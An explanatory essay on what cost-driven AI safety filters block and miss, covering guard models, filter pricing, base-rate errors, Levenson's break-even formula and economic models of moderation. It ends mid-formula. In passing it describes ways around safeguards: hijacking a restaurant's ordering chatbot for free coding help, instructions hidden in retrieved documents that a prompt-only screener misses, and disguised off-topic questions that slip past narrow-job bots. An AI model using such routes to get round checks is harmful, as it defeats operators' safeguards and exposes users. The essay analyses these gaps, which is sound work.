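# What cost-driven safety filters block and what they miss

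## What input filters do and who pays for them

Companies that run AI chatbots place automatic filters between the user and the model. A filter is a program, often a much smaller AI model than the one that answers, that reads a request or an answer and either blocks it or lets it through. Companies use filters to keep people from getting help with weapons, cyberattacks or self-harm, and also to keep a shop's assistant from discussing politics or a rival's products. Every check costs money to run, but blocking a request can save the company the larger cost of computing an answer, so the same filter can serve both to improve safety and to cut costs. People disagree about whether cutting costs this way helps or hinders safety.

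An *input filter* checks a user's request before the model answers it. An *output filter* checks the answer, before or while the user sees it. An *exchange classifier* checks the answer together with the conversation that led to it, because a list of chemicals may be harmless or dangerous depending on the question. All three can run on a *guard model*, a language model trained to label text as safe or unsafe. According to *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), the technical report on one such model, a service can respond to the model's verdict by logging the request, routing it elsewhere or escalating it, as well as by blocking it.

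The main model can also decline a request in its own words because of its training. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* lists these refusals separately from filter blocks. These refusals save less money than filter blocks because the model has to read the request and write the refusal.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a company runs a chatbot on a model rented from Amazon's cloud. AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* describes what happens when a customer types a question. Guardrails first checks the question against every policy the company has switched on, running the checks in parallel to reduce the delay. If any policy blocks the question, the customer gets a fixed message, and the company pays for the check but not for the model. If the question passes, the model writes an answer and Guardrails checks that too. If it blocks the answer, the company still pays for both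 checks and for the answer the customer never sees.

The checks can be very cheap. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 filters on detection, false alarms, delay and price. One of the best input filters, an eight-billion-parameter guard model called Qwen3Guard, took 0.19 seconds per request and cost about 13 cents per thousand requests, or less than half a cent per thousand when it processed them in batches. GPT-5.2, a general-purpose model used as an output filter, cost 95 cents per thousand and took over a second, and its detection rate was no better than the leading guard model's. For comparison, *You Don't Have a Token Problem. You Have a Policy Problem* (Levenson, 2026) prices 500-token answers (a token is a fragment of a word) from a mid-tier model at about $7.60 per thousand.

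Some filters need more computing. *Compute overhead* is the extra computing a filter needs, as a share of what the model itself uses. In a 2025 post on its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic put it at roughly 25% when one of its smaller models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, screened for the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. OpenAI runs a slower filter that reasons through a written policy case by case. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that such reasoning took up to 16% of all computing in some recent launches. To limit this computing in areas such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI uses a *cascade*, in which small, fast classifiers check everything and the slower filter sees only what they flag.

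Some services use a different model to answer blocked requests. When a filter blocks a request to Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's strongest public models, the chat application by default sends the request to a less capable model and tells the user. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* adds that the filters also check files, search results and stored memories, so text the user never typed can trigger them.

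Who pays for a blocked request depends on the company and has changed over time. According to Microsoft's *Plan to manage costs for Azure OpenAI Service*, Azure customers in 2024 were charged even when the content filter returned an error, because the service had done the processing. Under Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* in June 2026, customers paid nothing for a block that came before any output. The current version charges for such blocks in three categories: biology, attempts to extract the model's reasoning, and help with building competing AI models. Anthropic made this change because free blocks let people probe its safeguards at scale, and it chose categories in which it measures few false alarms. A biologist whose harmless question is blocked by mistake now pays for it.

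A small number of conversations reach human reviewers, whose wages do not fall when chips get cheaper. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* describes a mix of automated detection and human review. In Futurism, Noor Al-Sibai quoted the company's statement that conversations about harming others go to "a small team trained on our usage policies", which can ban accounts. OpenAI notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk to others. Its *Our commitment to community safety* mentions mental health and behavioural experts who help with hard cases.

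### Errors, and why rare harms produce so many

A *false positive* is harmless material that a filter blocks or flags. A filter that produces many false positives is *overblocking*. A *false negative* is harmful material that a filter lets through. Most filters produce a score, and the company sets a *threshold*, the score above which the filter acts. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful material but also blocks more harmless requests.

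These two errors harm different people. A false positive harms the user, who gets a weaker answer or none, and whoever built the product. In *Azure OpenAI API*, a post on Microsoft's question forum, a developer reported that the content filter had rejected a routine search for industrial safety equipment (dw-eastwind, 2026). This is one unverified complaint, but it illustrates the problem for developers. A false negative may harm someone who has never used the service, and it costs the company money only if the press, a regulator or a court takes it up.

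Anthropic has been unusually open about preferring false alarms to misses. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", in which the company sets its classifiers to fire on requests it knows are probably harmless. At launch they blocked almost every biology question. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports about 85% fewer biology blocks two months later, after the company rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it. Unlike moving a threshold, retraining can reduce both kinds of error at once. But Anthropic gave no figure for misses, writing only that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research.

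The share of requests that are harmful, the *base rate*, matters as much as the filter's quality. If 100 out of 1,000,000 requests are harmful, a filter that catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest will flag 90 harmful requests and about 1,000 harmless ones.

| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | about 1,000 | about 998,900 | 999,900 |

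About 8% of the blocks are correct (90 of roughly 1,090). If 1% of the requests were harmful instead of 0.01%, about 90% of the same filter's blocks would be correct. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) works through a similar case and warns that a common quality score for detectors, the area under the ROC curve, stays the same even when the share of correct interventions changes more than tenfold. A buyer who compares filters on that score will therefore miss the problem.

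Test results mislead in the same way when most of the test prompts are harmful. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (2026) tested three filters on 5,761 harmful prompts and 600 harmless ones, and concluded that almost nothing they blocked was harmless. That is true for this test, where nine in ten prompts were harmful. But one of the filters, Llama Guard 3, caught 73.6% of the harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 4.8% of the harmless ones. At those rates, it would correctly block 74 of the million requests above and wrongly block about 48,000. Perfect scores can also mislead. Qwen3Guard made no false alarms in the test by Waibl and colleagues, but that test had only 300 harmless prompts, all of them unambiguous. A filter that wrongly flags 1% of such prompts would still have about a one in twenty chance of making no errors on 300 of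 them.

A cascade, in which a stronger model reviews only the answers that a cheap first check flags, reduces false positives. *PGuard* (2026) reports that on a set of ordinary traffic, the built-in first check flagged 0.215% of answers, and the stronger model's review cut the share blocked to 0.056%. A cascade does not reduce false negatives, because the second stage never receives what the first one passed. A cheap first stage therefore has to be oversensitive, or part of the money spent on the second is wasted.

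How many false alarms is one catch worth? *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark of content filters, writes the expected cost of a filter as

R = (1 − π) × FA + π × λ × Miss

where π is the base rate, FA the share of harmless items the filter flags, Miss the share of harmful items it passes, and λ the cost of one miss relative to one false alarm. No filter in that benchmark was best for every π and λ. In the example above, the filter prevents 90 misses at the price of 1,000 false alarms, so (leaving aside what it costs to run) it is worth having once a miss is more than about eleven times as bad as a false alarm. For a recipe for a nerve agent that is an easy call. For a rude joke it probably isn't. And the answer depends on whose losses go into λ: a company that counts only its own will choose a different filter from one that counts the victim's.

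### Four ways money shapes the choice

The saving that gets the most attention is not having to compute answers to blocked requests, which has little to do with harm. Levenson puts the cost of screening one short prompt at about 0.003 cents. Screening the million requests above would then cost about $30, and the 1,090 blocks would save about $8 in answers, so a filter that blocks only rare harms does not pay for itself this way. To save more than it spends on screening, a company has to block many more requests. The obvious candidates are those outside the chatbot's job, such as holiday plans typed into an office assistant. Blocking these is known as *task moderation*. The saving also depends on how the company charges, since a block saves money under a flat monthly fee but loses a sale under a price per token.

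A company can also save money on the filter itself by choosing a smaller model, building a cascade or reusing computation that the main model has already done. *PGuard* reuses computation. It added 3.6% to serving costs, while a second large guard model raised them to as much as 2.7 times the original, and it scored slightly better than an established guard model on a measure that combines both kinds of error. A cheaper filter is therefore not necessarily less accurate, but a company that chooses on price alone risks missing more harmful inputs, and those misses are much harder to measure than the price.

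Reviewers' wages also affect how a company sets its filter. At one minute each, a person would need about 18 hours to read the 1,090 flagged conversations and nearly 17,000 hours to read all one million, so automation is unavoidable at that scale. But a company that wants to keep its review team small also has a reason to raise the threshold so that fewer conversations are flagged, even though blocking more would save money on answers. It could also let the filter's decisions stand without any review.

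Companies also use filters to protect their reputation and limit their exposure to lawsuits. *Brand safety* means keeping a company's name or advertisements away from material that could embarrass it. Google Cloud's *Gemini for safety filtering and content moderation* offers customers a sample instruction for an input filter, which it recommends running on a fast and cheap model. The instruction classifies attempts to elicit hateful or dangerous text as "unsafe", along with off-topic talk about sports or homework, criticism of the customer's brands, and discussion of competitors. Because these all get the same label, the number of "unsafe" requests blocked would not show how much harm the filter had prevented. The filter is told to answer "safe" when in doubt, which is the opposite of Anthropic's safety margin. Anthropic's list of filter categories also mixes purposes, since it includes biology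 and cyberattacks as well as help with competing AI models, which its commercial terms restrict.

When a user writes that he wants to die, these motives can lead to very different responses. Blocking the message is cheapest. A company that fears a lawsuit might send a fixed reply with a hotline number, and one that wants to keep wages low might leave out human reviewers. The user may need a long, careful answer and a person's attention, which is the most expensive option.

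### The social media precedent

Social media companies faced these choices first. In the United States, their legal position rests on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996. A year earlier, a New York court had held the online service Prodigy liable for a user's post partly because Prodigy moderated its boards, which gave other services a reason not to moderate. Congress reversed that with Section 230, which bars courts from treating a service as the publisher of what its users post and lets a service remove material in good faith without becoming liable for doing so. As a result, moderation became largely a business decision. It is doubtful whether the immunity covers chatbots, because it applies to information that someone else provided, and a chatbot's answer comes from the company's own model.

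Scholars who studied how the companies used this freedom found that commercial motives were central. The legal scholar Kate Klonick, in *The New Governors* (2018), traced platforms' rules partly to free-speech ideals and a sense of corporate responsibility, but above all to the economic need to give users a place where they want to stay. Tarleton Gillespie argued in *Custodians of the Internet* (2018) that moderation is a large part of what a platform sells. In *Behind the Screen* (2019), Sarah T. Roberts studied the people who do this work, which she named commercial content moderation, in company offices, at contractors and in call centres as far away as the Philippines.

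After outsourcing moderation, platforms turned to automation. They had long used software to match known illegal images, and in the late 2010s they gave classifiers a growing share of the judgement calls. When the pandemic hit in the spring of 2020, YouTube sent many reviewers home and let its software remove more videos without human review. It took down about 11 million between April and June, roughly double the usual number. In September it told the *Financial Times* that it was giving more of the work back to people because the software had removed too much.

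### Two views of the money

On one view, companies fund harm prevention for commercial reasons. Levenson makes the economic half of the case, arguing that screening a request costs so much less than answering it that, for chat-like traffic, blocking a small share of requests pays for the screening. He runs a company that sells such controls, but anyone can check his arithmetic. The rest of the argument extends his. Once a company screens every request for business reasons, checking for dangerous ones at the same time costs little more, and a company worried about its reputation will want to do so.

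The other view is that commercial motives displace harm prevention. Economists speak of *crowding out* when one aim pushes aside another because it pays better or is easier to measure. A filter budget could likewise go to catching off-topic chat and embarrassing sentences instead of rare dangers that are hard to detect and hurt outsiders. Competition adds to the pressure. *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the standard objection to expensive safety measures: a laboratory that pays for them gets undercut by one that does not. The post replies that a check costing a hundred times as much as normal operation, applied to 0.1% of actions, raises the total bill by only about 10%. This is how a cascade works, and it has the same weakness, because a cheap check has to pick out the right 0.1%.

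The two views predict the same behaviour wherever a harmful answer would also embarrass the company or land it in court. Their predictions differ when the victim is a stranger, the harm stays out of the news and blocking the answer saves no money. If commerce pays for prevention, filters should keep improving in those cases too as they get cheaper, but if it displaces prevention, companies will spend the savings elsewhere and the filters will keep missing those harms.

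## The arithmetic of filters that pay for themselves

The argument that a filter can pay for itself rests on a short calculation that Levenson published in July 2026 and applied to the off-task requests employees type into a company's internal chatbot. His company, Moonbounce, sells AI controls, so he has something to gain from the answer. His formula is sound, but it leaves out the cost of false alarms and treats harmless and dangerous requests the same.

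### Stolen tokens and the Chipotle chatbot

Large employers have begun to worry about the cost of their staff's AI use. The press report *‘Pretty Crazy’ Token Usage Is Testing Bosses’ Bet on AI* names Meta, Uber and Salesforce among the companies that have complained publicly, and some companies have started to cap usage.

Outsiders also run up bills. Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?* describes the best-known case. In March 2026, developers noticed that Pepper, the ordering bot of the restaurant chain Chipotle, would answer programming questions and write Python code. One of them, Maksim Soltan, found a way to send requests to the bot from his own software. Another, Rob Dezendorf, connected it to an open-source coding tool, named the result ChipotlAI Max and published a guide to doing the same with the bots of Lowe's, Home Depot, Sephora and Expedia. Chipotle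 soon fixed the flaw. The episode is weak evidence of a costly problem, though, because a law professor told Gizmodo that it had made no meaningful difference to Chipotle's costs.

Vercel, a web hosting company, gives a more expensive example from its own site. It uses the term *inference theft* for the unauthorised use or discounted resale of AI answers that someone else pays for. On April 12, 2026, traffic to the chatbot in Vercel's documentation rose to about ten times its normal level. At the peak rate of 1,300 requests a minute, the bill would have exceeded $10,000 a day, or roughly half a cent per request. Willison (2026) summarises an investigation by Matt Lenhard into resellers, mostly in China, who offer cheap access to AI models by abusing free trials, routing traffic through unprotected support bots and sometimes using stolen credit cards.

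Vercel's remedy, which it also sells, is to check whether a person or a program sent each request before answering it. Because the check ignores what the request asks for, it lets through a person who wants instructions for a poison and blocks a program that wants a soup recipe. Vercel reasons that checking is so much cheaper than answering that a company should check every request. Levenson took that idea from Vercel and applied it to the content of requests.

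### The break-even formula

Call the average cost of answering a request M and the cost of screening it S. The company pays S on every request and saves M on each one it blocks. If it blocks a share b of its traffic, screening therefore pays for itself when

b > S / M

Levenson then splits this ratio into quantities that a company can look up:

- k is the price of an output token divided by the price of an input token.
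- r is the number of output tokens per input token in a typical request.
- c is the screener's price per token divided by the main model's input price.

If a request has n input tokens and the main model charges p for each, screening costs c·p·n and answering costs p·n + k·r·p·n. Dividing the first cost by the second cancels n and p and leaves the break-even share:

b* = c / (1 + k·r)

Levenson's example is a 20-token prompt with a 500-token answer, on a model priced at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, so k = 5 and r = 25. He assumes a screener at half the model's input price (c = 0.5). The break-even share b* is then 0.5/126, or about 0.4%, which means the company has to block about one request in 250 to recover the cost of screening. Screening 1,000 such requests costs about 3 cents and blocking 20 of them saves about 15 cents, which leaves the company about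 12 cents ahead. With his least favourable values for chat (c = 1, k = 4, r = 10), the break-even share is only 2.4%.

The check also saves money only if it finishes before the model starts. OpenAI's *Guardrails*, a guide for developers, explains that by default the check runs alongside the model to reduce delay, so the model may already have used tokens when the check stops it. To avoid spending money on those tokens, developers have to switch to the slower setting. The guide's example is a check that stops a customer support bot from doing maths homework.

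Levenson writes that 50,000 people making off-task requests a few times a day would cost a company millions at frontier-model prices. At the prices in his example, three such requests per employee each working day would cost about $280,000 a year, or less than $6 per employee. The cost would reach millions only with a more expensive model or much longer answers.

### Whether real traffic fits the formula

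Levenson's value for k is realistic. *Network and Systems Performance Characterization of MCP-Enabled LLM Agents* (2025) reports that output tokens cost four to eight times as much as input tokens. On the price list in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock*, the ratio is 5 for Claude Sonnet 5 and 6 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only about 3 for the cheaper DeepSeek v3.2.

The cost of screening is harder to estimate. The same list offers a guard model, GPT OSS Safeguard 20B, at $0.07 per million input tokens, about a fortieth of Sonnet 5's price. But Levenson counts only the 20 tokens of the prompt, and the guard model also needs the policy it applies as input. If the policy runs to 500 tokens and the model generates 200 tokens of reasoning, one check costs about 0.008 cents, and the break-even share rises to 1%.

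Levenson also calls c = 1 "truly the worst case", but AWS's filters are an exception. *Amazon Bedrock pricing* says AWS bills text filters in units of up to 1,000 characters, so checking a 20-token prompt costs as much as checking a full paragraph. A unit costs 0.015 cents in the United States, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails reduces pricing by up to 85%* (2024). That is two and a half times what it costs for Sonnet 5 to read the 20-token prompt, so a company would have to block 2% of its traffic to break even. Before the price cut, the topic filter cost almost seven times as much, and the break-even share was 13%.

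The formula is most sensitive to r, and Levenson's assumption about r is also the one furthest from measured traffic. *State of AI* (2026) analyses requests sent through OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many companies' models. The average request had more than 6,000 input tokens and about 400 output tokens, so r was about 0.07, compared with Levenson's 25. Much of this is due to programming, where the input often includes long stretches of code. An office chatbot would look different, but it also sends the model more than the user's question. Adding 1,000 tokens of standing instructions to Levenson's 20-token prompt lowers r to about 0.5.

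| Case | c | k | r | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levenson's example | 0.5 | 5 | 25 | 0.4% |
| Same, with AWS's topic filter | 2.5 | 5 | 25 | 2% |
| Same as Levenson's, with 1,000 tokens of instructions | 0.5 | 5 | 0.5 | 14% |
| Average OpenRouter request | 0.5 | 5 | 0.07 | 38% |

The last two rows assume that the screener reads everything the model reads. As r approaches zero, the break-even share approaches c, because reading then accounts for almost all of the cost of both the screener and the model. Levenson likewise writes that nobody should expect a filter to pay for itself in retrieval and summarisation, where a company feeds in thousands of tokens of documents and gets a few hundred back.

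### Which requests are worth blocking

Levenson's M is an average over all requests. To see which ones a company would want to block, it helps to price them individually. The model below is an illustration and does not come from Levenson. A company that blocks a request gains

m − v + λh

where m is the cost of answering that request, v is what the answer is worth to the company, h is the expected harm to other people if the model answers, and λ is the share of that harm that comes back to the company through lawsuits, fines or bad press. (This is a different λ from the one in *Safety-Flag*'s formula.) Someone who counted everybody's losses would set λ to 1.

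At $15 per million output tokens, a 2,000-token holiday plan costs 3 cents to write and a 60-token dangerous answer costs 0.09 cents. Suppose neither is worth anything to the company and the dangerous answer has a one in 10,000 chance of causing $1 million of harm, so h is $100. For comparison, the table also includes an ordinary work question whose answer saves an employee a minute, worth 50 cents.

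| Request | m | v | h | Gain from blocking if λ = 0 | Gain from blocking if λ = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday plan | 3 cents | 0 | 0 | 3 cents | 3 cents |
| Dangerous answer | 0.09 cents | 0 | $100 | 0.09 cents | $1 |
| Work question | 0.75 cents | 50 cents | 0 | −49 cents | −49 cents |

When the company bears none of the harm, blocking the holiday plan is worth 33 times as much to it as blocking the dangerous answer. If answering the dangerous question is worth even a tenth of a cent to the company, for example because a subscriber might otherwise leave, the company loses money by blocking it.

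Very little liability is enough to reverse the order. With h at $100, blocking the dangerous answer becomes more valuable once λ passes about 0.03%. If h is $1, λ has to reach about 3%. A company that saves money this way therefore still has good reason to block answers that could lead to a famous disaster, but much less reason to block answers whose harm is small for each victim, or whose victims never learn that a chatbot was involved.

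Levenson's other points strengthen the tilt towards blocking long answers. He observes that off-task requests tend to be long and indulgent, and that one such request to an AI agent can set off searches, tool calls and further rounds of generation. Blocking these requests therefore saves more money, whether or not they are dangerous. In Levenson's example, a filter must block 4,000 requests in a million to break even. If 100 in a million are harmful, at least 3,900 of the blocked requests are not.

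If a company's topic filter is a guard model that reads a written policy, adding a harm filter may take only a few more lines of policy. AWS bills topic filters and harm filters separately, at the same price, so adding the harm filter doubles the cost of screening each prompt and raises the break-even share in Levenson's example from 2% to 4%. The extra cost is only $150 per million short prompts, but a company that adopted filters to save money would see it as pure expense.

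Organisations without a profit motive face the same trade-off. *Output guardrails* (2024) records how the team behind GOV.UK Chat, the British government's chatbot, compared several separate checks on its answers with one combined check. The team chose the combined check because it tested well and used less time and money, although separate checks would have been more transparent. *Output guardrails* highlights false positives because they would make the service less useful, and describes missed inappropriate messages as "acceptable in a closed pilot". That judgement was reasonable for a restricted group of users, but it would be harder to defend for a service open to everyone.

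### Screening only what the user typed

Levenson handles long inputs by showing the screener only the user's own words, without the instructions, documents and earlier messages that go to the model. Suppose the user typed 20 of the 6,000 input tokens in an average OpenRouter request. At half of Sonnet 5's price, screening all 6,000 would cost 0.9 cents, while screening the 20 costs 0.003 cents, and the break-even share falls from 38% to about 0.1%. If the check runs before the system fetches any documents, each block also saves the cost of fetching and reading them, so the long inputs that made screening unprofitable now add to the savings.

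AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* tells developers they might need to check only the user's prompt and leave out search results and conversation history.

Levenson claims only that the prompt usually shows whether a request is on-task. That is plausible for a holiday plan, but the prompt alone is a poor guide to danger. Suppose a man spends ten messages describing how much he hates his brother, who takes heart medicine, and then types "How much would be too much?" On its own, the last message could come from a worried relative. An exchange classifier is meant for this kind of case, but it needs the conversation, which Levenson advises withholding from it.

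An attacker can also hide instructions, such as to forward the user's files to a stranger, in a web page or email that the model retrieves. If the user asks the assistant to summarise that document, a screener that reads only the prompt will miss the attack, because the request itself is harmless. Anthropic's filters for Claude Fable 5 read retrieved documents too. In the OpenRouter example, checking everything means reading 300 times as many tokens as checking the prompt alone.

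AI agents add further gaps. According to OpenAI, its input checks run only on the first agent in a chain. If that agent passes work to others, developers have to add separate checks on the tools those agents use and on the final answer. Levenson's input check saves money by stopping an off-task job before it starts, but it doesn't catch a job that starts out harmless and goes wrong several steps later.

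### Bots that do only one job

A chatbot that does only one job should refuse most dangerous requests because they are not part of the job. A bot that takes burrito orders doesn't need a list of chemical weapons to refuse questions about them, and nobody has to update its filter when someone thinks of a new way to ask. If this works, a filter that a company bought to save money also prevents harm.

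There is some evidence that it does. In *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*, Chua, Chan and Khoo (2024) describe off-topic filters that two of them built at Singapore's Government Technology Agency with a university intern. Each filter compares the user's prompt with the chatbot's instructions to estimate whether the prompt is off-topic. The team had no real traffic for training, so it used GPT-4o to generate more than two million pairs of instructions and prompts, half of them off-topic, and used a small part of these. The filters are tiny by current standards. One has a base model of 33 million parameters and takes about 0.03 seconds per prompt on an old graphics card.

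On 17,201 invented pairs, the better filter caught 99% of the off-topic prompts, and 99% of the prompts it flagged were off-topic. The team then took harmful prompts from other collections and paired each with the instructions of a randomly chosen bot. Although the filters weren't trained to recognise harm, they flagged 83% to 99% of the prompts in HarmBench, a standard collection, and 74% to 86% of those in a collection of harmful prompts specific to Singapore. But this was an easy test, because the random pairing meant that the harmful prompts were almost never related to the bot's job.

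The same results cast doubt on the savings. With equal numbers of on-topic and off-topic prompts, the better filter's scores imply that it wrongly flags about 1% of legitimate prompts. In an office where 2% of requests are off-task, it would correctly block about 20 requests per thousand and wrongly block about 10. At Levenson's prices, the 30 blocks save about 23 cents and the screening costs 3 cents. If each wrong block takes up one minute of an employee's time, worth 50 cents, the company loses about $5 to save 20 cents. It would break even only if each wrong block cost no more than about 2 cents, or two to three seconds of the employee's time. Levenson's formula leaves out the cost of wrong blocks because it treats every blocked request as money saved.

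Many developers skip the separate filter and tell the main model to stay on topic, although a refusal from the main model saves less money than a block by a filter. Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025), in *OffTopicEval*, tested how well this approach works. They wrote instructions for 21 bots with narrow jobs, such as helping a bank's customers or a company's staff, and ran them on a range of models. The off-topic requests were exam questions on subjects unrelated to the bot's job. They also had another model rewrite each question so that it looked like part of the job but still had the same answer.

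The paper reports that models on average failed to refuse 12% of the plain off-topic questions and 71% of the disguised ones. Averaging the English results of the twelve open models in its main comparison gives a worse picture for the plain questions, about 30% missed, and a similar one for the disguised questions, about 74%. Commercial models did better, but the cheaper model from each company had a serious weakness that the flagship mostly did not share:

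| Model | On-task requests accepted | Plain off-topic requests refused | Disguised off-topic requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 99.9% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 97% | 99% | 37% |
| GPT-5 | 99% | 98% | 63% |
| GPT-4o mini | 65% | 98% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95% | 95% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 8% | 78% |

GPT-4o mini reliably refused off-topic requests, but it also refused a third of the on-topic ones. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better. But a company that chooses its chatbot's model on price is likely to be using one that performs more like the weaker models in the table.

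Lei and colleagues also tried adding a sentence after each request that told the model to go back to its instructions. This raised Llama 3.3's refusal rate for disguised questions from 4% to 85% while barely reducing the share of legitimate requests it accepted. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, however, the same sentence cut that share from 97% to 57%. In another experiment, after a staff-helper bot running on Llama 3.3 had answered one disguised question, its refusal rate for plain off-topic questions fell from 99.6% to 53%. This is an argument for a separate filter, and even for Levenson's advice, since the conversation cannot influence a filter that never reads it.

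The exam questions were harmless, so these failures show only that the bots answered questions outside their assigned job, not that they gave dangerous help. A bot that answers a disguised algebra question may still refuse a disguised question about explosives, because its safety training is separate from its restriction to one job. In that case, the restriction would have contributed nothing to the refusal.

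Users don't have to disguise a harmful request that falls within a bot's job. A pharmacy's bot has to discuss doses, even though some users may be planning an overdose, and a coding assistant has to write programs, some of which could be malware. One of AWS's examples is a banking application that blocks requests for illegal investment advice. A topic filter would let those requests through because the subject is close to the bank's own business, so the bank needs a rule specifically against illegal advice.

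General assistants have no narrow task for a filter to enforce. Chua and colleagues acknowledge that "off-topic" loses much of its meaning when a bot is told to chat about anything. Such use is common. In *State of AI*, roleplay made up about half of all tokens that open models processed on OpenRouter, and the study suggests that people choose these models partly for their looser content filters. A burrito bot that refuses to discuss explosives therefore prevents little harm if the person asking can turn to a general assistant. The company running that assistant has no off-task traffic to block, so it has to pay for a harm filter without the savings that Levenson describes.

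## Economic models of why platforms moderate

Social media companies spend heavily on removing posts that cost them almost nothing to show, so the savings don't cover the cost of moderation. The same is true for the company behind a general assistant. Economists have modelled why a company that seeks only profit would moderate anyway, and how strictly. Most of these models describe social networks funded by advertising, so some of their assumptions fail for chatbots.

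### Removing some users to attract others

Liu, Yildirim and Zhang (2021), in *Social Media, Content Moderation, and Technology*, describe a single platform whose users both post and read. Each user has a position x between 0 (mildest) and 1 (most extreme) and posts material to match. The population is spread evenly over this range. Three things decide whether a user joins:

- Posting is worth αx, so extreme users value it most.
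- Reading is worth v, minus a penalty for each post more extreme than the user's own. Milder posts bother nobody.
- A user whose posts the platform removes gets nothing from posting and also suffers a cost c. Because c is larger than v, anyone who is certain of removal leaves.

The platform chooses a cut-off y and removes everything more extreme. If its filter is perfect, everyone above y leaves, and a user at or below y gets

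αx + v − (y² − x²)/2

from joining. A platform that lives on advertising earns the same amount from each user, so it wants as many as possible. A subscription platform sets a price as well as a cut-off, and people join only if the service is worth the price to them.

With v = 0.25 and α = 0.2, values from one of the paper's illustrations, extreme posts on an unmoderated platform drive away everyone below 0.53, leaving 47% of the population. An advertising platform that sets the cut-off at 0.71 loses the top 29% and gains the bottom 53%.

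| Policy | Cut-off | Share of people who use the platform |
|---|---|---|
| No moderation, advertising | none | 47% |
| Most profitable with advertising | 0.71 | 71% |
| Best for users as a whole | 0.61 | 61% |
| Most profitable with subscriptions | 0.41 | 41% |

When it moderates, the subscription platform is the strictest, because its mildest reader has to find the service worth paying for, not just bearable. But it is less likely to moderate at all, because its fee already keeps mild users away and those who remain mind extreme posts less. Under either business model, moderation stops being profitable once people care enough about posting compared with reading.

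Liu and colleagues checked these predictions against the written rules of 103 platforms. Only two did not moderate, and both relied mainly on subscriptions. Platforms with advertising tended to have looser rules. This fits the theory, but two platforms are very few, and written rules don't show what a company enforces.

The theory also depends on how readers react to extreme posts. *Implications of Revenue Models and Technology for Content Moderation Strategies* (2021), a later version by Liu and colleagues, considers readers who mind only how much more extreme a post is than their own views, rather than how extreme it is in absolute terms. A milder feed doesn't benefit these readers enough to make them join, so the platform never moderates.

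### Why a company may not want a better filter

Real filters make mistakes, which Liu and colleagues model by assuming that a filter removes material above the cut-off with probability ½ + k and material below it with probability ½ − k. The filter is perfect at k = ½ and no better than a coin toss at k = 0.

An advertising platform can earn more with an imperfect filter than with a perfect one, even if the perfect one is free. In the example above, with c = 0.3, a perfect filter leaves the platform with 71% of the population. A filter that is right 80% of the time lets one extreme post in five through, which is enough to bring back the most extreme 23% of people. To keep its mildest readers, the platform has to lower the cut-off to 0.61 and loses some users in the middle. It still has 84% of the population, and advertisers pay the same for each person. If the filter gets much worse, too many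 mild users leave and profit falls again. The advantage also disappears if people find removal very frustrating (a large c), because the extreme users then stay away.

In this theory, a subscription platform always prefers the perfect filter, because a better filter brings it more users and lets it charge each of them more.

An imperfect filter can also end up removing only posts it should have kept. Suppose the filter in the example is right 95% of the time. Users above the cut-off now expect to lose nearly all their posts, so they leave. The filter still removes 5% of the remaining users' posts, all of them wrongly. Yet the feed is milder than it would be without moderation, because the threat of removal has driven the extreme users away. A high share of wrong removals is therefore weak evidence against a filter unless one also knows what people would post without it. The same applies to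 a chatbot whose filter blocks mostly harmless requests, if would-be attackers have given up.

### When advertisers object

In the theory above, advertisers don't care what appears next to their advertisements. Madio and Quinn (2024), in *Content moderation and advertising in social media platforms*, assume that they do. If n people use the platform and it leaves an amount θ of unsafe material online, an advertiser who pays the price p gains

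rn − λθ − p

where r is the revenue from reaching one user and λ is the damage to the brand from unsafe material. Users pay nothing and gain

u + φθ − γa

where u is the value of safe material, a is the number of advertisements and γ is how much each one annoys them. The number φ is positive if users enjoy unsafe material and negative if they dislike it.

Removing unsafe material therefore protects advertisers' brands and changes the size of their audience. In the version that Madio and Quinn solve in full, the platform removes unsafe material only if λ > rφ. If users enjoy unsafe material enough, the platform leaves all of it online and advertisers put up with the damage.

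The two theories differ on whether an advertising platform can be too strict. In Liu and colleagues' model, an advertising platform that moderates is always laxer than would be best for its users. Madio and Quinn find that it can remove more than would be best for users, advertisers and the platform together if users hardly care about the material but advertisers have a lot to lose. It can also be too lax when users and advertisers both dislike unsafe material, because a safer platform attracts more advertisements, which annoy users.

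The effect of raising λ also depends on the cost of moderation. With values from the paper's illustrations, raising λ from 0.45 to 0.7 increases the share of unsafe material that the platform removes from 39% to 67%. If moderation costs two and a half times as much, the same change reduces the share from 13% to 10%, because it is cheaper for the platform to compensate advertisers with a lower price. This supports the view that cheaper filters lead companies to prevent more harm, but only for harms that advertisers worry about.

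In ProMarket's *The Economics of Content Moderation on Social Media* (2022), the economist Rafael Jiménez-Durán doubts that platforms need to remove posts to protect brands. Advertisements discourage use because they demand users' attention, so people who post hateful material will use a platform less if it shows them more advertisements.

### Two kinds of crowding out

These theories treat a company as a single decision-maker. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, look inside it, at an employer who wants several things from a worker but can measure only some of them. Suppose the worker puts effort t₁ into one task and t₂ into another, the employer pays w₁ and w₂ per unit, and the worker's cost C depends only on total effort. The worker then maximises

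w₁t₁ + w₂t₂ − C(t₁ + t₂)

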